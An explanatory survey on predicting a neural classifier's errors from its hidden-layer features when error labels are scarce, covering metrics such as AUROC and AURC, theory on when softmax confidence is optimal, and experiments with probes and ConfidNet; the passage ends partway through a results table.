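# Predicting a neural network's errors from its hidden layers when labels are scarce

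## The task, the labels it needs and how success is measured

Error prediction means estimating how likely each of a trained classifier's answers is to be wrong. Researchers also call it failure prediction or misclassification detection. A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, even when that class is wrong. With estimates of which answers are doubtful, users could send those cases to a person or a back-up system and accept the rest. One family of methods predicts errors from the numbers the classifier computes on the way to its answer. How useful these methods are in practice depends on how many labelled examples they need and whether they still work when the data change.

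A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The numbers that arise between the input and the output are the hidden-layer features, and the last hidden layer is the penultimate layer. In the notation of Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, φ(x) stands for the penultimate features of an input x. One linear step turns them into a score for each class, the logits:

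z(x) = Wφ(x) + b

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability. That probability is called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, and it is available for every answer without extra computation.

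The base classifier is the network whose errors someone wants to predict, and it normally stays unchanged. An error detector is any function that scores how likely the base classifier's answer is to be wrong. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) already serves as one, since a low value suggests that the answer may be wrong. A detector that reads the hidden layers can use more information. ViT-B/16, an image classifier that Shin and Kim tested, has 768 penultimate features, which MSP reduces to a single number. The detector is often a probe, a small and usually linear model trained on the frozen network's features.

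A language model writes text instead of picking from a list of classes, but researchers can still label its answers right or wrong once they have decided what counts as right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", let it answer freely, compared each answer with a reference ("Hartford") and recorded a 1 if it was correct or a 0 if it was wrong. They used an automatic rule to make the comparison for most of their datasets, and they left out refusals. A language model's hidden-layer features are called hidden states. There is one vector of them for every layer and every token (a word or piece of a word), so the experimenter also has to choose which layer and token to use.

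In each experiment, the rule for labelling answers right or wrong affects what a detector learns. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used two rules. On multiple-choice questions, any choice that differed from the reference answer was an error. In an open-ended task, the model had to recall the catalogue identifier of a hacking technique or software weakness from its description, and a response was an error if it contained an identifier that isn't in the catalogue. Under the second rule, a real identifier for the wrong technique would count as correct, so a detector fitted to those labels learns to spot invented identifiers rather than wrong answers in general.

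### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Error prediction is easy to confuse with calibration, which measures whether confidence matches accuracy on average. Of all the answers with confidence 0.8, for example, about 80% should be right. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, stress that a score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for picking out errors. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. A poorly calibrated score can still be useful for picking out errors, because changes such as squaring every confidence value spoil the calibration but leave the order of the answers unchanged.

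Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that are unlike the training data, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate how this differs from error detection with an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. It mistakes an ordinary bear, of a kind well represented in its training data, for an ape, but correctly labels an ape of a breed missing from that data. An OOD detector that flags the ape and passes the bear is right about both inputs, but as an error detector it would raise a false alarm on the ape and miss the error on the bear.

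*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives different optimal rules for error prediction and OOD detection. If the true probabilities were known, the best rule for error prediction would accept an answer whenever the probability of the most likely class is at least 1 − c, where c is the penalty for rejecting an answer and the penalty for accepting a wrong one is 1. The best rule for OOD detection compares densities, accepting x when p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) exceeds (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of familiar inputs. For example, if two classes form two bell curves on a line, inputs midway between the curves could belong to either class, so errors are concentrated there. Inputs far beyond the outer side of either curve are unfamiliar, but the classifier assigns a high probability to the nearer class, so MSP is high where an OOD detector should reject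 the input.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model or detector was fitted on and the data it is used on. Jaeger and colleagues sort the shifts that matter for image classifiers by what happens to the classes. A corruption shift degrades the picture through noise, blur or compression but leaves the correct class unchanged. New subclasses are unseen varieties of a known class, like the unfamiliar ape. New domains are changes of source or setting, such as scans from another hospital's machine or satellite pictures from another season. In all these cases a correct answer still exists, and the base classifier may well give it.

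New classes are different because the right answer is not among the classifier's options. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of showing the ape-and-bear classifier a meerkat or, less like its training images, a house number. Every answer to such an input is wrong, so detecting that the input is unfamiliar is the same as predicting the error. This is true only for new classes, so a good result on them is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on blurred pictures or images from a new scanner.

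### Three label budgets

Experiments on error prediction draw on labels from three budgets, and a claim to need few labels may concern only one of them.

The most numerous labels are usually class labels, the correct answers used to train the base classifier. The training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 of them, and ImageNet, the standard large collection with 1,000 classes, has over 1.2 million.

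Researchers also need error labels to fit or tune the detector. An error label records whether the base classifier was right or wrong on one input. *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2021) sets it to 1 if the classifier's top class equals the class label and 0 otherwise. So researchers need an input's class label before they can compute its error label.

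The remaining budget is for labels from the new distribution, once the data have shifted. These labels can be used to refit the detector, reset its threshold or check whether it still works. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to choose thresholds that should keep the error rate among accepted answers below 15%. The error rate stayed below 15% on test images from the same source, but began to exceed it as the images became more heavily corrupted. Measuring the excess requires labels for the corrupted images.

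A method described as "training-free" or as needing "no extra labels" may still need labels. Shin and Kim call their detector, CANARY, training-free because it trains no new network. But it stores the penultimate-layer features of the training images that the base classifier got right, sorted by class, which requires the class label of every training image. It then tunes one weight on a labelled validation set. It needs no labels from the shifted data, which reduces the labelling needed by someone who still has the original training set, but doesn't help someone who downloaded the network without it.

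Error labels are scarce even where class labels are plentiful. If a classifier is right on 95% of 1,000 labelled examples held out from its training, those labels yield about 50 errors. A linear probe on 768 features has 769 parameters to fit, and it would have about 50 errors to learn from, or fewer if some must be kept for testing. More accurate classifiers yield even fewer errors. Jaeger and colleagues kept 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation. At the test accuracies they report, such a set would contain about 56 errors from their convolutional network (94.35% accurate) and about 12 from their vision transformer (98.76%).

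The original training set is large and already labelled, but Zhu and colleagues point out that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving few or no errors to learn from. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reused the training set with a graded target, the probability that the base classifier gives to the true class. Luo and colleagues later found that a detector with this target accepted every error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where 0.9% of predictions were errors. It did the same on ImageNet, where about 16% were errors, so the rarity of errors cannot be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues also blame the complexity of the images, which makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart.

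### Measuring a detector

A detector that accepts every error at one threshold may still give wrong answers lower confidence scores than right ones, in which case a stricter threshold would catch them. Researchers therefore usually measure how well a detector ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The most common measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if four correct answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and one wrong answer scores 0.6, the AUROC is 0.75 because three of the four correct answers score higher than the wrong one.

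Calibration does little to improve AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, divides all the logits by one fitted number before softmax. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to a ResNet (a common type of image network) on CIFAR-100, AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.847.

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the answers a user accepts, which AUROC does not measure. The curve plots this error rate, called risk, against coverage, the share of answers accepted, starting with the most confident. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) bases its measure on this curve. The curve for the five answers is as follows.

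| Answers accepted | Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 (the wrong one) | 0.8 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1/5 |

AURC, the area under this curve, is the average of the last column, (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20)/5 = 0.09. Lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected error rate when coverage is picked at random. Even a perfect detector cannot reach zero here, because full coverage includes the wrong answer. With the wrong answer ranked last, AURC would be 0.20/5 = 0.04. Excess AURC is the difference between the actual AURC and this minimum, here 0.05. On a real network the curve can be steep. Geifman and colleagues show a CIFAR-100 classifier that is wrong on about 29% of all test images and on about 6% of the half with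 the highest MSP.

Each measure has a weakness that matters when comparing papers. AUROC doesn't reflect how accurate the base classifier is. This is harmless when all detectors work on the same frozen network. But a method that retrains the network changes which answers are wrong, and Jaeger and colleagues warn that it can gain AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. AURC takes accuracy into account but penalizes confident errors disproportionately, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). In the example, moving the wrong answer from last place to fourth adds 0.05 to AURC, while moving it from second place to first adds 0.20. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all answers instead of by the accepted ones, so each step the wrong answer moves up the ranking adds 0.04.

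Geifman and colleagues introduced the excess to allow comparisons between problems, but it still varies with the classifier's error rate. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) therefore divides it by the excess of a random ranking, whose AURC equals the error rate. For the five answers, this gives 0.05/(0.20 − 0.04), or about 0.31, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

MSP is the score to beat, whichever measure is used. Researchers were using softmax outputs to reject doubtful answers from neural networks in the 1990s, and a 2017 conference paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel made MSP the standard baseline for deep networks. It has proved hard to beat. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a score based on whether an answer stays the same under six mild changes to the image, such as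 a slight rotation or blur. On clean data, it did worse than MSP in every family of models they tried. For frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

Rounding error can make the MSP baseline look weaker than it is. Jaeger and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic many of a vision transformer's top probabilities round to exactly 1, which erases the order among its most confident answers. On CIFAR-10 this alone lowered the AUROC of MSP from 0.949 to 0.859, so a new detector no better than correctly computed MSP could appear to win by nine points.

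## Theoretical reasons why hidden layers might reveal errors

A classifier computes its output from its hidden features, so an error detector that reads those features can recompute the output and ignore everything else. The best possible detector using the hidden features must therefore do at least as well as the best one using the output alone, and so at least as well as maximum softmax probability (MSP).

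*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves a general version for two-class problems. If z is a function of x, the best classifier using only z has at least as high an error rate as the best one using x. In error prediction, the two classes are "right answer" and "wrong answer", x is the hidden features and z is MSP. The theorem mirrors the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

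This is weak support for hidden layers, because the advantage may be zero. The same theorem favours the raw input over the hidden layers, since the network computes its features from the input. The theorem also concerns the best possible detectors, which nobody can find without unlimited labelled data. A stronger case requires showing that the hidden layers hold useful information that MSP lacks, and that a detector can extract it with the labels available.

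### When MSP is already optimal

Suppose the softmax probabilities were the true probabilities of each class given the input. The chance that the answer h(x) is wrong would then be

r(x) = 1 − p(h(x) | x)

which is 1 − MSP, because the classifier picks the most probable class. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) gives the true probability of the chosen class as an optimal confidence score, a result known as Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow. Two inputs with an MSP of 0.9 would each have a 10% chance of a wrong answer, however much their hidden features differed, so the features couldn't help anyone decide which to reject first.

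Any gain over MSP must therefore come from a departure from this ideal. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) identify the kind of departure required for two-class predictors that output a probability p(x). They compare a detector's estimate of the loss with the expected loss if p(x) were the true probability, which for squared loss is p(x)(1 − p(x)). The detector's advantage is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of this baseline.

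They relate this advantage to multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match outcomes within many groups of inputs as well as overall. Each group corresponds to a test function c with values between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest value of |E[(y − p(x))c]| over all allowed tests, where y is the true label, 0 or 1, and p(x) is the predicted probability that y is 1. For tests built from the candidate detectors, the advantage is at most twice the multicalibration error. Conversely, a multicalibration error of β makes an advantage of at least β² possible.

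A detector that predicts errors better than the classifier's own estimate also exposes a flaw that someone could use to improve the classifier. Gollakota and colleagues apply this to networks with an extra output that predicts the loss from the last few layers. Either the extra output adds little to the network's own estimate of its loss, or the main output could be better. The detector may still be useful to someone who cannot retrain the network. The paper also notes that the benefit of hidden features over the raw input is computational, since a small detector can't recompute the features from the input as a powerful enough one could.

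Their experiments used tables of bank customer data and detectors that read the input and the prediction, not hidden layers. The detectors had a clear advantage over poorly calibrated predictors such as naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. They had almost none over small neural networks and other predictors that were well calibrated from the start.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for rejecting both likely errors and inputs from outside the training distribution. The rule combines the highest class probability with the density ratio used in the best rule for out-of-distribution detection, and it reduces to Chow's rule when there are no outside inputs. When there are such inputs, a measure of familiarity could improve rejection even if the class probabilities for familiar inputs were perfect.

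### Calibrated scores that cannot rank

Good calibration does not make MSP optimal. Imagine 200 answers, all with an MSP of 0.8, from two groups of inputs.

| Group | MSP | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 95 | 5 |
| B | 0.8 | 65 | 35 |

In total, 160 of the 200 answers are right, or 80%, so MSP is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every answer has the same score and ties count as half. Suppose that a hidden feature identifies the group, and a detector uses it to rank group A above group B. A randomly chosen right answer is in A with probability 95/160, and a randomly chosen wrong one is in B with probability 35/40. Both are true of 52% of pairs, which the detector ranks correctly. In another 43% of pairs, both answers are in the same group, so they tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.52 + 0.43/2, or about 0.73.

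*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this kind of flaw grouping loss, which arises when inputs with the same confidence have different true probabilities. The paper splits a classifier's expected loss into calibration loss, grouping loss and an irreducible part due to chance. In the example, the mean squared error of MSP as a forecast of correctness is 0.16. Calibration loss is zero. Grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225, because each group's accuracy is 0.15 away from 0.8. The remaining 0.1375 is irreducible if the input reveals nothing relevant beyond the group. Recalibrating cannot remove the grouping loss, because any function of MSP gives all 200 answers the same score.

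Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for grouping loss in real networks. They took images that a network classified with similar confidence, divided them into regions using features from the penultimate layer, and compared accuracy across the regions. Most of the 15 ImageNet-trained networks they tested had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They found little or none on ordinary ImageNet images. Their method gives only a lower bound, so it could have missed some, but the pattern suggests that hidden features can add the most information when the data have shifted. However, finding the regions required labels from the shifted data, so the experiment doesn't show that a detector fitted before the shift would have found them.

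*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) found similar groups in language models, using 12 models and four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar needed labelled outcomes to train a representation that separated the regions. When they averaged over neighbours in the raw hidden states instead, they mostly recovered the model's general overconfidence. Hidden states may therefore contain the relevant information without placing similar errors close together, in which case a detector based on simple distances will miss it.

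### Feature collapse

A network may also lose relevant differences between inputs before its last layer. *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) describes the ideal outcome of training as a mapping that keeps all the input's information about the class label and as little other information as possible. Two inputs that differ only in ways that don't help distinguish the training classes can then end up with the same features, which is called feature collapse.

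*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only on dogs and cats. When someone shows it a mouse, the mouse's features are still far from a cat's in the middle layers. By the penultimate layer the difference has almost vanished, and the network confidently classifies the mouse as a cat. The paper connects this with neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards the class average late in training. It measures collapse at a given layer by dividing the variance within classes by the total variance, and treats a ratio below 0.2 as a sign of collapse.

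Earlier layers may keep information about the input that the last layer drops, since each layer has at least as much of it as the next. Benkert and colleagues prove that if the first layer maps different inputs to different features, some weighted sum of the distances at all layers reproduces the distance between the inputs. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can find those weights, or that the preserved differences are related to errors. Early layers also keep irrelevant details such as lighting and background, and they separate the classes less well. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore look for the layer that separates the classes best among those that have not collapsed. The two teams built detectors that use earlier layers, called TULIP and probabilistic skip connections respectively.

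The mouse is an easy case for the argument, because it belongs to a new class and every available answer is wrong. In an ordinary error, the network might label a cat "dog". If the cat's features in the penultimate layer are the same as a typical dog's, no detector at that layer can catch the error, though one at an earlier layer might. If the picture is so blurred that it could show either animal, no layer will reveal the error.

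### Directions that do not affect MSP

Shin and Kim give a geometric reason to look beyond MSP. Write s for MSP as a function of the penultimate features φ. A small change δ in the features changes s by approximately

∇s · δ, where ∇s = Wᵀ∇_z s

Here W holds the weights of the last layer and z the logits. At any given input, the gradient ∇s is a single direction in feature space, and small changes perpendicular to it leave MSP the same to a first approximation. ViT-B/16 has a 768-dimensional feature space, so these changes can occur in 767 independent directions.

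The last layer can preserve all the information in a network's features when there are at least as many classes as features, as in ViT-B/16, which maps 768 features to 1,000 logits. Taking the largest softmax probability then reduces those logits to one number, so a detector could recover some of the lost information from the full set of logits. It can recover less when the network has few classes, because the last layer itself discards information. With 512 features and ten classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit.

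Blind directions are necessary for a gain over MSP, but they do not guarantee one. Shin and Kim point out that the argument is local, because the gradient's direction varies between inputs. Any smooth score that turns 768 numbers into one has at least 767 blind directions at each point. MSP would therefore have them even if it equalled the true probability that the answer is right, and then no detector could improve on it. To add information, a signal must vary in directions that leave MSP unchanged and also differ between right and wrong answers with the same MSP. Only experiments can show whether such a signal exists.

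### Few errors and many parameters

Even if the hidden features contain a useful signal, a detector has to learn it from the available labels. The linear probe in the earlier example had 769 parameters to fit from about 50 errors. With 769 or fewer labelled examples, such a probe can usually reproduce any pattern of "right" and "wrong" labels exactly, even a random one, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will work on new answers. Penalties on large weights reduce this freedom, but they don't identify which directions in the hidden features predict errors.

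Turgeman and Tirer give a formula for the cost of extra dimensions in a simple model. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with variance σ² in every direction. A classifier estimates the two centres from N labelled examples per class and assigns each new point to the nearer one. With separation S = ‖μ‖²/σ², its error rate is approximately

Q( √S / √(1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

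where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If the two clouds stand for right and wrong answers and S is 1, the formula gives the following.

| Features | Labelled errors (with as many right answers) | Answers the detector misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 50 | 37% |
| 768 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 50 | 50 | 21% |
| Any number | Unlimited | 16% |

Cutting the features from 768 to 50 helps almost as much as collecting 20 times as many errors, provided the cut preserves the whole separation between right and wrong answers. Hidden features can therefore be more useful than the raw input, even though they cannot contain more information about the errors than the input does. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, contains 150,528 numbers. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) has the same advantage because it is a single number, and it needs no error labels.

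Turgeman and Tirer prove that, in their model, unlabelled data are enough to learn a reduction that preserves the separation between the two clouds. This works because the difference between the clouds is the only thing that makes the data vary more in one direction than in others. In real hidden features, however, the largest variations are likely to separate the base classifier's own classes, such as cats from dogs, and a reduction that keeps only those variations may discard the difference between right and wrong answers.

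Another way to avoid the shortage of errors is to model the features of correctly classified examples and flag departures from them. In a set of 1,000 labelled examples with 50 errors, such a detector can learn from 950 examples instead of 50, and the original training set, if available, may supply many thousands more. If errors are rare, unlabelled examples will also do, since most are correctly classified. The benefit comes from the larger supply of data. The model itself need not be simple, since a mean and a full covariance matrix for 768 features have 296,064 parameters.

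Bayes' rule shows what this approach leaves out:

P(right | φ) = p(φ | right)P(right) / [p(φ | right)P(right) + p(φ | wrong)P(wrong)]

A model of normal features estimates p(φ | right), the density of features among right answers, but not p(φ | wrong), the density among wrong ones. Ranking by the first density alone works if errors tend to occur where right answers are rare, but fails when a misclassified input has features typical of the predicted class. For example, a cat whose features lie in the middle of the dog cluster gets high confidence from the detector, and probably from MSP too. Feature collapse makes such cases more likely. The detector can also wrongly flag unusual inputs that the classifier gets right.

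A detector trained on known errors can in principle catch the misplaced cat, if the features still differ at all and the training errors include enough similar cases. But it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. In the two-group example, suppose the data shift so that group B becomes 95% accurate and group A 65%. A detector trained before the shift would still rank A above B, however many labels it had, and its AUROC would now be about 0.27, well below chance, while MSP's would remain at 0.5.

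### The gap to an ideal ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a way to measure how much of a classifier's shortfall a better detector could remove. A selective classifier declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. They compare it with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy a but accepts every right answer before any wrong one. When the ideal classifier answers a fraction c of inputs, called the coverage, its accuracy on those inputs is 1 if c ≤ a and a/c otherwise. The selective-classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual one. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the excess AURC.

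They bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise is the uncertainty that remains even for the best possible classifier, because the input does not settle the class.
- Approximation error is the extra inaccuracy of the actual classifier compared with the best possible one, on the inputs it accepts.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the accepted answers with an equal number of answers chosen for their true probability of being right.
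- Statistical error comes from measuring the gap on a finite test set. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test examples.
- The last term covers practical problems, chiefly incomplete training and distribution shift.

A hidden-layer detector can directly reduce only the ranking error term. Bayes noise and approximation error depend on the task and the frozen classifier, so a detector can flag inputs where they are large but can't correct the classifier's answers. It might also limit the damage from distribution shift if its signal still predicts errors after the shift. But a detector fitted to too few errors can rank inputs worse than MSP does.

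In the two-group example, at a coverage of one half, MSP cannot distinguish the groups, so the accepted answers are 80% accurate on average. The ideal accuracy is 100%, so the gap is 0.20. A detector that accepts only group A raises accuracy to 95% and removes 0.15 of the gap. The remaining 0.05 comes from noise or the classifier's own mistakes, and no reordering based on the group can remove it. The terms in the bound can add up to more than the gap. For MSP, ranking error is 0.15, and noise and approximation error among the accepted answers total 0.20, so the bound is at least 0.35 for a gap of 0.20.

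Calibration methods that preserve the order of the scores change neither ranking error nor AUROC. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are three or more classes, because the probabilities of the less likely classes grow at different rates. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one answer's confidence falls from 0.576 to 0.411 and another's from 0.512 to 0.428, so their order reverses. They expect few such reversals in practice, and found that temperature scaling left the gap largely unchanged on CIFAR-100.

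They also tested whether hidden features could supply a better ranking. They trained a small network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from its 512 penultimate features, and tracked the small network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence as the classifier trained. The advantage barely changed on CIFAR-10 but grew substantially on CIFAR-100 and on a set of car photographs, which suggests that a detector could add more on these harder tasks. However, the advantage is a reduction in squared error, which can come from better calibration as well as better ranking. The error predictor also learned from a fifth of the original training set, which is 10,000 labelled images for CIFAR-100.

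## Experiments with detectors trained on known errors

The most direct way to build an error detector is to train it on the base classifier's recorded mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot's small network learned this way, as did a series of earlier detectors that differ mainly in which features they read and what they learn to predict. The basic design has two models and four steps:

1. Train the base classifier on one part of the labelled data, then freeze it.
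2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not train on, and store the hidden-layer features of each.
3. Compare each answer with the class label, and record an error label.
4. Train a second model to predict the error labels from the stored features.

In use, the base classifier processes a new input as usual, and the second model turns the classifier's hidden-layer features into a confidence score. This step needs no labels.

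Step 2 should use examples that the base classifier was not trained on, because it makes few errors on its training data. Corbière and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network that classified 95.56% of its training images correctly, but only 65.96% of its validation images. However, setting aside labelled examples for the detector leaves fewer for training the base classifier. Researchers have also trained second models on frozen features to output a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over possible class probabilities) or to predict whether language models' answers are correct.

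### Probes at every layer

In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019) applied the design to every layer of a ResNet. They divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 30,000 for the base classifier, 10,000 for the detector and 10,000 for tuning. The base classifier reached 90.4% accuracy on the test images, while the reported figure for the same network in the standard setup was 92.5%. At 90.4% accuracy, the detector's 10,000 images would contain about 960 errors.

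The detector has two stages. First, a linear probe at each of 17 points in the network learns to predict the image's class from the features at that point alone. Each probe outputs ten numbers, one per class. A second model takes all 170 numbers and learns to predict whether the base classifier is right. It can use disagreements between layers, such as an output that favours "dog" when the probes a few layers earlier favour "cat".

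For the second model, Chen and colleagues tried logistic regression and boosted trees. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the 170 numbers into a probability. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. They also trained both kinds of model on the ten output probabilities alone, to separate any gain due to training on errors from any gain due to reading the hidden layers.

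They ran the experiment once with clean labels and once after replacing 30% of the class labels used for training with random wrong ones. The test labels were clean both times. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Detector | What it reads | Clean labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Highest output probability | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | All output probabilities | 0.91 | 0.79 |
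| Boosted trees | All output probabilities | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | Probes at every layer | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Boosted trees | Probes at every layer | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With clean labels, boosted trees trained on the probes' outputs only matched maximum softmax probability (MSP), despite 10,000 error labels and access to every layer. Logistic regression on the probes did worse than MSP, and Chen and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation. With wrong labels in the training data, the boosted trees on the probes beat MSP by 0.14. Boosted trees that used only the network's output beat MSP by 0.06, so the probes account for the other 0.08.

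The difference under label noise is large enough to matter in practice. With a threshold that accepted 70% of the right answers, 95% of the answers the boosted probes accepted were right, compared with 87% for MSP. When Chen and colleagues added CIFAR-100 images, whose classes the network had never learned, these figures fell to 71% and 54%.

The most likely reason the gain appears only under label noise is that the noise damages MSP more than it damages the hidden layers. The last layer is fitted most directly to the wrong labels. The boosted trees relied mainly on the two highest class scores in the last layer when the labels were clean, but almost ignored that layer and relied on layers 12 to 16 when the labels were noisy. This fits the theoretical argument that hidden features can add nothing when the output probabilities are already correct. Shin and Kim also link the gain from their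 CANARY detector to the quality of MSP, using two fine-tuned versions of the same ViT-B/16 to rule out differences in architecture.

Two other differences may have contributed. The noisy base classifier was right on only 77.4% of the test images, and at that rate the detector's 10,000 images would contain about 2,260 real errors instead of 960. The probes were also trained on 10,000 labelled images that were not used to train the base classifier, which would help most when the base classifier was trained on bad labels. Chen and colleagues did not compare their detector with a separate classifier trained on those images, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

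The detector's own error labels were also unreliable, since a wrong class label usually produces a wrong error label. At these rates, about 4,500 of the 10,000 answers would count as errors, and about half of those would actually be right. Yet this does less harm than it might seem. If an answer has probability q of being right, the probability that its error label says "right" is

0.7q + (0.3/9)(1 − q)

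The second term covers wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. The total rises with q, so random labelling mistakes shrink the difference between reliable and unreliable answers without changing their order. Systematic mistakes could change the order, for example if human labellers confused the same two classes as the classifier.

Chen and colleagues used 30,000 class labels for the base classifier and another 20,000 to fit and tune the detector. They used no labels from a new distribution.

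In *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, DeChant, Han and Lipson (2019) trained a second network to predict whether a base network was right, using either the base network's final output or a single intermediate layer. The predictions were 65% to 85% accurate across a range of tasks and networks. Because that range covers both kinds of input, it shows that single layers carry some information about errors, but not that they carry more than the output does. Accuracy is also hard to interpret, because if a classifier is right 90% of the time, a detector that always predicts "right" is 90% accurate and catches no errors. Training the second network requires error labels, which record whether the base network was right on each example.

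### Predicting the probability of the true class

Corbière and colleagues trained their detector, ConfidNet, on a different target, the probability that the base classifier gives to the true class. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" 0.65 and "cat" 0.34. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.65 whichever animal the picture shows, but the true-class probability is 0.65 if it shows a dog and 0.34 if it shows a cat.

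If the probability that the network assigns to the correct class were known, it would separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly. A value above 1/2 guarantees a right answer, because no other class can have a higher probability. With K classes, a value below 1/K guarantees a wrong answer, because the average probability is 1/K and some other class must be above it. Values in between can occur with right or wrong answers, but Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap on CIFAR-10.

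The true-class probability can't be computed without the class label, so ConfidNet estimates it for new inputs. It passes the penultimate features through five fully connected layers to a single output between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the squared difference between this output and the true-class probability. Corbière and colleagues then copy the base classifier's earlier layers and fine-tune the copy as part of ConfidNet. This leaves the base classifier's answers unchanged but roughly doubles the computation.

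They chose a graded target, the true-class probability, because errors are scarce. A plain error label is the same for every right answer, whereas the true-class probability also distinguishes a narrow success from a clear one. They compared the targets by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of real errors among flagged answers, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the errors. A random ranking scores about the base classifier's error rate. On CIFAR-10, the graded target scored 0.499 and plain error labels scored 0.480.

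Even with unlimited data, the graded target can rank answers wrongly. A squared-error fit learns the average true-class probability for inputs with the same features. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, that average is the sum of their squares. For example, an answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 has a sum of 0.50, and one with 0.6 and four times 0.1 has a sum of 0.40. A perfectly fitted ConfidNet would therefore give the first answer a higher score, although it is wrong 50% of the time and the second only 40%. MSP would rank them correctly. This problem can occur only with three or more classes.

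Finding enough errors to learn from was a bigger problem. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) compared ConfidNet trained on the base classifier's training set with ConfidNet trained on a held-out tenth of the data. The AUPRs are listed below, with MSP for comparison. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Data and base classifier | MSP | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, held-out tenth |
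|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 0.473 | 0.597 | 0.382 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.361 | 0.455 | 0.319 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 0.462 | 0.486 | 0.432 |
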